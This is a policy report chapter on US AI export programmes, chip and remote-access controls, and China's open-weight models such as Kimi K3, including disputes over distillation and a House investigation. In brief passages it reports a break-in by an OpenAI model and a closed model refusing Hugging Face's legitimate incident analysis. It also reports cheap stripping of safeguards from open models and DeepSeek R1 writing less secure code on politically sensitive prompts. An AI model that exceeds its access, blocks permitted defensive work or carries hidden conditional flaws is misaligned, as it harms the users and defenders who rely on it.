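The United States offers other countries American chips, models and loans, but it has not tried to found a global AI organisation like WAICO. It also restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy from American suppliers or rent abroad. Officials hope that the exports will make American technology the default in most of the world and that the restrictions will keep Chinese developers behind. Some people who worry about AI's dangers also defend the restrictions, because they think a larger American lead would leave more time for caution.

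### What the Action Plan asks of other countries

The international chapter of the July 2025 Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes to export the whole AI stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to "all countries willing to join America's AI ...". According to the plan, these countries will turn to America's rivals if American companies don't meet the demand.

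The chapter also says that allies should copy American export controls and not "backfill", meaning supply China with goods that American firms may not sell it. For allies who refuse, the plan suggests secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims control over some foreign goods made with American technology. It recommends agreements among willing countries rather than relying only on treaty bodies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticizes the plan for treating partners mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

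That is fair to most of the chapter, but not to its biosecurity section, which calls for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and for allies to adopt the same practice. Screening would protect people in every country, including China, and no American company would gain a market from it.

### The export programme

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). Its aim was to get other countries to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". The order makes federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance available to selected exporters. It also tells the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to look for foreign rules that make American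 products less competitive.

The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration published the conditions in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026). Companies apply as a consortium able to supply all five layers of a package: computing hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from China or another "country of concern", and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign "national champion" can provide the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country. Applicants must name their foreign competitors, and their case is stronger where American help could persuade a buyer not to choose Chinese technology.

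The Commerce Department received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia in November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 lead companies, several of them leading more than one consortium. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the consortia get priority in export licence reviews but no guarantee of a licence, a loan or a buyer. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

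Commerce officials describe AI exports as a contest with China. David Fogel, the assistant secretary whose staff promote the packages abroad, told Congress in July that "this is a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. He has about 200 people in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft, and not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Microsoft and IBM hardly need the government to introduce them in most capitals, but a government loan might sway a buyer in a poorer country who would otherwise choose on price.

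The programme does little to address dangerous AI capabilities. Consortia must describe how they will protect privacy and secure their systems, and Commerce considers whether they follow American cybersecurity standards. These conditions are useful to government buyers worried about hacking. But the selection criteria do not require anyone to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or to show buyers the results of such a test, even though CAISI is part of Commerce.

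### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate coalition called Pax Silica, which it announced in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals needed to make them. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed its joint statement on AI opportunity, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, presents AI as a source of growth rather than a technology to constrain. His projects include $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

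On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and that protecting sensitive technology is a shared task. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the signatories took on no immediate trade restrictions.

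Six of the ten also helped found the network of safety institutes in 2024, so several Pax Silica members know how to test AI models. The group on security and resilience could take up testing, but none of the five groups lists it as a task.

Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, called the declaration a step towards "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology through alliances (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). A day after the signing, the Commerce Department released a rule that required new licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the Emirates and disrupted Israeli chip designers' business. Pax Silica evidently gives its members little protection from American export policy.

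### How the chip controls work

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications. It refuses nearly all of those subject to a "presumption of denial" but may approve those given "case-by-case review".

The controls began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the first two rounds aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 the Biden administration issued rules that added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

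Trump loosened one part of this system. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Among the conditions Baker McKenzie lists, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory must also check every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more capable than stated in the application. The US government does not require outside testing of models trained on these chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre company, also reports a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume.

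Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this capacity was for Chinese firms.

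That month the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy none, and dozens in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) reports that the administration was worried about malicious actors using AI for cyberattacks and human rights violations. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. This left doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips, until BIS (2026) issued guidance a year later that these subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips they obtained in the meantime. Other chips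 probably reached Chinese companies through smuggling. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* mentions a case in which American prosecutors allege that a Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS issued a rule on renting on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

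A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the 750 H100 or H200 chips that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. That many chips can run a sizeable commercial service, but leading developers train models on clusters of tens of thousands or more.

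The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence. It could use them to serve customers or run small experiments, but could hardly use them for one large training run. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't reveal who its customers are, the supplier must assume that the rule applies.

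National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule reaches chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use.

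The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

| Who wants the chips | American requirement in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company in China buying H200s | A licence, which BIS considers case by case |
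| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buying advanced chips | A licence, wherever the subsidiary is |
| A Chinese company renting more than 12 million TPP from a data centre abroad | A licence for the chip supplier, or for the data centre if it already has the chips |
| A Malaysian company buying advanced chips for use at home | A licence |
| An American company buying them for its site in Malaysia | No country licence, but monthly reports |

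The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives Microsoft an advantage over any local competitor in a market where the Commerce Department is promoting American AI packages. The choice of countries looks less political, since it includes both Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, and Indonesia and Brazil, which signed the WAICO agreement.

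The rule may not survive in its present form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its controls, and it had backed a bill that would let it regulate such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22, but it has not become law, so a company could argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to impose the rule. BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government.

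Two Chinese ministries objected on 17 November to the rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since a data centre in Johor may now need permission from Washington to keep a customer who has broken no Malaysian law.

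### The American line at summits

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned European governments against excessive regulation and warned everyone against technology from authoritarian states. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

In January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from dozens of international organisations. They included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. The decision is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which tells diplomats to use America's position in international bodies to counter authoritarian influence. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* had already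 described the administration as almost hostile to such bodies, and said it seemed more annoyed by regulation than by Chinese influence.

A month later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Kratsios presented the details of the export programme, including its offer to foreign national champions. The Atlantic Council observes that the administration has focused its international attention mostly on exports since the plan came out.

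Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These promises are weak, and Washington and Beijing lost little by staying away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, though Google and Meta did not, so the French government got a safety commitment from some American developers without the American government taking part.

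### The argument that a lead buys safety

People who worry more about catastrophe than about market share can also support chip controls. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a country that is short of them should reach each new level of ability later. In the meantime, the leading developers can test a dangerous ability and help others prepare for it. If they have a seven-month lead, they can spend three months on precautions and still be four months ahead. Without a lead, any pause would let a competitor who may take fewer precautions get ahead. Amodei's September essay follows this reasoning.

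Controls may also limit the number of developers who can build AI with dangerous capabilities. A small group of developers can agree on safeguards more easily than a large one, and governments can monitor it more closely.

Anthropic's lead with Mythos gave defenders about four months to find and repair flaws before a comparable model, GLM-5.3, was free to download. During that time, only selected organisations could use Mythos. Nobody has shown how much of the lead came from chip controls rather than American money and research.

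The official reasons for the controls are mostly about military power, but the November rule depends mainly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters and little on what the customer does with the chips. A criminal group based outside the restricted countries could rent 10,000 chips without triggering the data-centre control, while a Chinese hospital network would trigger it with 800. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also cancels a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced that control, but anyone who obtained weights through theft or transfer would gain a dangerous ability without paying to train a model.

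### Whether the lead is spent on speed

A lead over China would give the United States room to be more cautious about AI, but wouldn't guarantee that it will be. When Trump shelved the stricter testing order in May 2026 and ruled out "brakes" in September, he treated the lead as something to protect and showed no interest in using it to allow more caution. The people Qian asked in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough.

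Supporters of the controls can plausibly reply that Washington would have even less patience for safety if China had caught up. It might have dropped the June order's 30-day review if a Chinese model had been the best in the world at the time. But that would show only that a lead is necessary for caution, and supporters usually claim more than that. Until officials name a lead at which they would slow down, companies will use the extra months as they like, mostly to build the next model.

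### Whether controls push China towards its own chips

Chinese officials and state media routinely respond to each new restriction by saying it will strengthen Chinese innovation. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), for example, links to a commentary titled "Higher walls, stronger innovation". If they are right, the controls will delay China by a few years and then leave the United States with no influence over Chinese computing.

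The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. They also made those chips harder to produce, because the United States restricts exports of manufacturing equipment and memory as well as finished processors. By Kahl's figures, American firms control most of the world's AI computing power. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but Chinese models have still come within months of American ones.

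Trump's policy on the H200 rests on a different theory, that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can keep buying them. This policy is hard to reconcile with the November rule. An American licensing officer has some control over chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the operator wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but very little over the same chips once they are in Shanghai. For safety, it would make more sense to let Chinese companies rent chips under supervision and refuse to sell to them, yet Washington opened the way to sales ten months before it restricted renting.

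A shortage of chips may also harm safety if it leads Chinese laboratories to do less safety testing, as some of their staff told Graylin. The US government could respond by licensing computing time only for safety tests, although inspectors might struggle to distinguish these tests from ordinary development.

### Whether controls sour cooperation

China's commerce ministry said the November rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that the ministry's warning came days before their summit. The leaders met anyway and discussed military uses of AI. China had also protested in June against the guidance on subsidiaries, then agreed in September to set up the incident channel. Chinese leaders seem able to denounce the controls and discuss AI risks in the same month.

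The damage may be greater among people with less authority. BAAI's place on the Entity List, for example, complicates its contacts with American researchers. Other obstacles would remain even if every control were lifted. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) points to the two governments' disagreement over the role of the United Nations. Whether Washington should offer chips in return for safety commitments is a question for the talks.

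### Governance or market share

American export policy governs AI in other countries more directly than WAICO yet can. An American agency requires data-centre operators in Thailand to investigate who owns their customers. Licences for the Middle East carry what the administration called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give Malaysian regulators information that few other governments have.

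These rules control who gets computing power but place few requirements on developers before they release a dangerous model. The government could extend the rules so that a licence for a large data centre requires the operator to report very large training runs, or its customers to test their models for biological and hacking risks. Such a condition would apply to developers even in countries with no AI law, and American companies would have little reason to object if Washington required the same of them. Washington does not currently do so, which would make the condition hard to defend abroad.

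Foreign governments follow the American rules mainly because they need the chips. That works while no other company can match Nvidia's chips, but it has not convinced them that Washington's judgement is sound. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. The US government has endorsed 33 consortia under its export programme, but they still have to find buyers among these governments.

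## China's open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at the Shanghai conference. It published the model's weights on 27 July, and anyone who downloaded them can keep them, whatever either government later decides. Within days of the launch, American officials accused Moonshot of stealing from an American company, and the Trump administration was again discussing whether to restrict Chinese models.

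### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) presented this as a world record for an open-source model. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, conceded that the model trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall quality.

K3 takes less computation to run than its size suggests. It consists largely of 896 experts, or specialised sub-networks, and uses 16 of them for each token. By Moonshot AI's figures, about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4 percent of the total. But all the weights have to be in memory. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading K3 takes at least 20 of them.

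Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, change and sell Kimi K3 free of charge, with two main conditions for large companies. A business that sells direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added only the display requirement to a standard free licence, as Willison points out.

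Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for online access to K3. On the day it published the weights, seven providers were already offering K3, mostly at the same price, through OpenRouter, an American service that routes requests to different models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost more than three times as much in October, at $10 and $50, according to Inc. Russia. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional finding that American models can cost up to 30 times more than Chinese ones.

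### A free model with paying customers

Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it had run short of computing power, as TMTPost's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* reported. Its annualised revenue still rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). Giving the weights away probably lost Moonshot few sales, since most customers don't have 20 H100s available to run the model.

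American companies also hope to profit from K3. NVIDIA (2026) put it on its developer platform on 20 August. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in early talks about hosting it, and Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimi K3 Operator Moonshot Reportedly Files For Hong Kong IPO*.

Many American companies were using Chinese models before K3. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and now belongs to SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. According to Inc. Russia, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the company had halved its AI spending by moving to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

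On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of American use has stayed above 30 percent since February 2026, up from an average of 11 percent a year earlier, according to Straight Arrow News. In August, open-weight models of all origins, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of American requests. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to try different models, so these figures may exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. They also exclude the use of models that companies run on their own machines.

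### Where the influence comes from, and where it stops

A user in Jakarta or Nairobi who downloads Kimi K3 needs no American licence, can keep all data in the country and need not worry about being cut off. These advantages and the low price have made Chinese models very popular. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). By March, developers had published over 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which users improve the models, which attracts more users.

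Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without popular models. K3 came out on the day 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, which promises a shared open-source ecosystem. Xi then urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". A week earlier, at a UN conference in Geneva, Chinese officials and executives had made the same case to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Semafor calls this "token diplomacy", in which China offers AI in place of the ports and railways it used to offer.

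Xi also describes AI as a public good, and K3 partly is one, since one person's use of a copy doesn't prevent anyone else from using theirs. But the companies also have commercial reasons for releasing their models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the state had not pressed them to close their weights, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Text models earn little in China, so the companies depend increasingly on foreign customers, and open releases help advertise their models. Moonshot can change its terms with the next model, as it did between K2 and K3.

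Beijing has little control over the copies that people already have. It can't switch them off, and users can retrain them to answer questions that Chinese censors would block. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption still creates dependence that gives the Communist Party leverage, even if nobody in Beijing acts. This argument is more convincing for future models than for existing ones, because a company that has built its products around Kimi will want the next version, and Moonshot decides whether and when to release it.

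Changing suppliers may also be easier than CNAS fears. Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek and could presumably switch again. Cursor has told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, but the country is developing a national model on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem more comfortable with Chinese models, according to Semafor.

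### The safety dispute

The case against open-weight models is that developers cannot recall them and users can often remove their safeguards easily, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). The House committees that investigated Chinese models put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing, which a criminal gang can afford. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that CAISI had seen.

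A Chinese open-weight model may have helped an attacker break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee says the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether a closed model would have refused to help.

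In July, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate and respond to a break-in by an OpenAI model. The company had first asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but that model mistook the request for hacking and refused, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. Open weights can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, and they reduce the world's dependence on a few companies that may refuse a request or, like Anthropic in June, have to cut off their customers.

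Openness also lets outsiders look for flaws without asking the developer. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write dangerously insecure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects, a flaw that an ordinary coding test would miss. But outsiders can only find so much, because nobody can read trillions of numerical weights the way a programmer reads source code, and Chinese developers often keep their training data secret. DoorDash treats a model's output as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, but not that the original was safe.

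Moonshot tried a different precaution with K3.1 Pro, the successor it announced in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and says the model is therefore worse than closed models at finding software flaws. Removing the data is harder to undo than a refusal, because a user has to teach the model the missing skill. It would also make K3.1 Pro less useful to a company in Hugging Face's position. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model nonetheless overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

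Neither government's conduct fully matches its stated position. According to Just Security, the Trump administration supports open models as long as American companies make them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American policy towards closed models as a de facto licensing regime. Such a regime is at odds with the government's desire for the world to rely on those models.

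Xi Jinping has called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, but his government has begun to treat the export of open weights as a security issue. It also requires models, open or closed, to pass political tests before companies can offer them to the public.

### The charge of distillation

Companies routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own large models. American officials object when a Chinese developer distills an American model without permission. The developer sends the model huge numbers of questions, often through false accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain the original's skills without its safeguards, so the practice is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

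In April 2026 a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3, and of obtaining advanced chips directly and through data centres in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and warned of sanctions.

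Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model and credited its own innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timing made it likely that Fable 5 had "no impact as a distillation teacher". The dates support him, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out and had to suspend it for 18 of them. That left Moonshot less than three weeks of access. It could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but they can hardly explain most of K3's ability. The timing doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

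In September, Anthropic made a more specific accusation: that Moonshot had secretly passed its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. Anthropic also said it believed Moonshot had trained on those answers. Moonshot had not responded publicly when Bloomberg reported this in an article carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic is a competitor, but unlike outside sceptics such as Lambert, it can examine the traffic on its own service. If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model had their data sent to an American company.

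Just Security recommends taking such disputes to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports for infringing intellectual property. The commission would test the evidence, whereas sanctions would let the government act on unproven accusations.

### The House report

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. It covered the models' origins and training, how companies acquire them, and distillation. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), it also examined whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

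The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, including records of the companies' internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed-door meetings with officials and academics. These three companies can explain why they chose Chinese models, but they are not a representative sample of American business.

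The table compares the five findings with the public evidence for them.

| Finding | Public evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use in the US, but much of the use is hard to track | OpenRouter's data and the companies' own accounts | How many companies run them privately |
| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance attract users, and no American open model competes on price and performance | Published prices and benchmark scores | What it costs to run the models privately, which the committees did not evaluate |
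| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, and American firms help supply training data | Accusations by the White House and Anthropic | How much of the progress comes from distillation |
| Beijing uses open release deliberately to create dependence, and the stage of charging for it has begun | A State Council call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and K3's licence | Whether state strategy or commercial interest drives the releases |
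| The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour | Tests by CAISI and Anthropic, and CrowdStrike's work on DeepSeek | Whether current models contain serious hidden flaws |

The first two findings have the best public support. The third and fourth go further than the public evidence. Chinese developers can distil American models and also do good research themselves, and the laboratory leaders whom Graylin met gave business reasons for openness. Uren finds the committees vague on the fifth finding, since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. The classified annex may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't judge it.

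The chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They are right that models are even harder to trace, because a developer can adapt and rename one. Few users of Composer 2 would have guessed that it began as Kimi. But a company that runs K3 on an isolated American server doesn't depend on Moonshot to keep it working.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. They also want to share more information about threats, punish illicit distillation, and work with allies on lasting rules. A government order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from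 civilian agencies.

They also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such access would allow distillation with permission. Uren favours this approach because American companies will keep using Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

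### What Washington could do about Chinese models

Officials had considered and dropped the first three of these options before K3 came out:

- *Adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List.* Straight Arrow News reports that Americans would then need a licence to access their software. But the list is mainly a control on exports, and Just Security finds it a puzzling way to limit what Americans can use. Z.ai is already on it, and Hugging Face still used GLM-5.2.
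- *An official advisory.* In 2025 the NSA and the national cyber director's office considered a warning that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models. It would have prohibited nothing.
- *Conditions on hosting.* An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Few could honestly guarantee the security of any model, so this might have worked as a ban.
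- *Emergency economic powers.* The president could restrict transactions that involve Chinese models, though a free download may involve no transaction with the developer.
- *Compulsory disclosure.* In November the administration was considering making companies reveal publicly that they use Chinese AI. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, the aim was to discourage use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

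None of these would remove a copy that someone has already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at certain points in the chain. Large hosting companies are one point, because most users can't run a model the size of K3 themselves.

Daniel Remler, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a plan that relies on cloud companies in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The first step is to test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. Remler saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In the second step, NIST would turn the tests into voluntary standards for cloud companies to adopt, and the government would later make those standards a condition of its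 contracts. Remler thinks $60 million a year would pay for a testing centre that could do this work.

The third step is to restrict models that fail, under a Commerce Department programme that covers foreign information technology. The department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it issued a rule against a whole category of products, Chinese technology for connected cars. Remler thinks published test results could define a similar category of AI models, and would be more persuasive to allies and courts than a sudden ban. Separately, Remler wants tighter chip controls and sanctions to weaken China's developers.

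The plan's weak point is its standard. Remler would apply it to every model but already expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing, partly because it would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". That would make it look like a ban on Chinese models. The standard would also test resistance to jailbreaks, but users can strip the safeguards from American open models too, so a strict and fair test might exclude the domestic alternatives that Congress wants to fund.

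Just Security's other article proposes a narrower test for all capable models, American or Chinese, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the American market. China could hardly object in principle, since it screens foreign models before Chinese users can access them.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, objects to restrictions because he says they would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, he called the two companies a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition and urged the rest of Silicon Valley to resist. On 27 July, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI later joined them, which weakens Sacks's charge against it. Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a blanket ban on open weights but supports measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety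 tests for all sufficiently capable models.

Sacks has a point about incentives, since a ban on K3 would remove a cheap rival to Claude. But the other side has interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Google and Amazon, which joined the appeal, were negotiating to host K3. The companies' motives don't show whether K3 is dangerous, but they are a reason to rely on public tests.

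### Beijing considers limits of its own

Nine days before Xi called for more open source, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. According to The Wire China (2026), the dilemma is that as Chinese models approach the frontier, each open release may spread dangerous abilities that Beijing can't control any better than Washington can.

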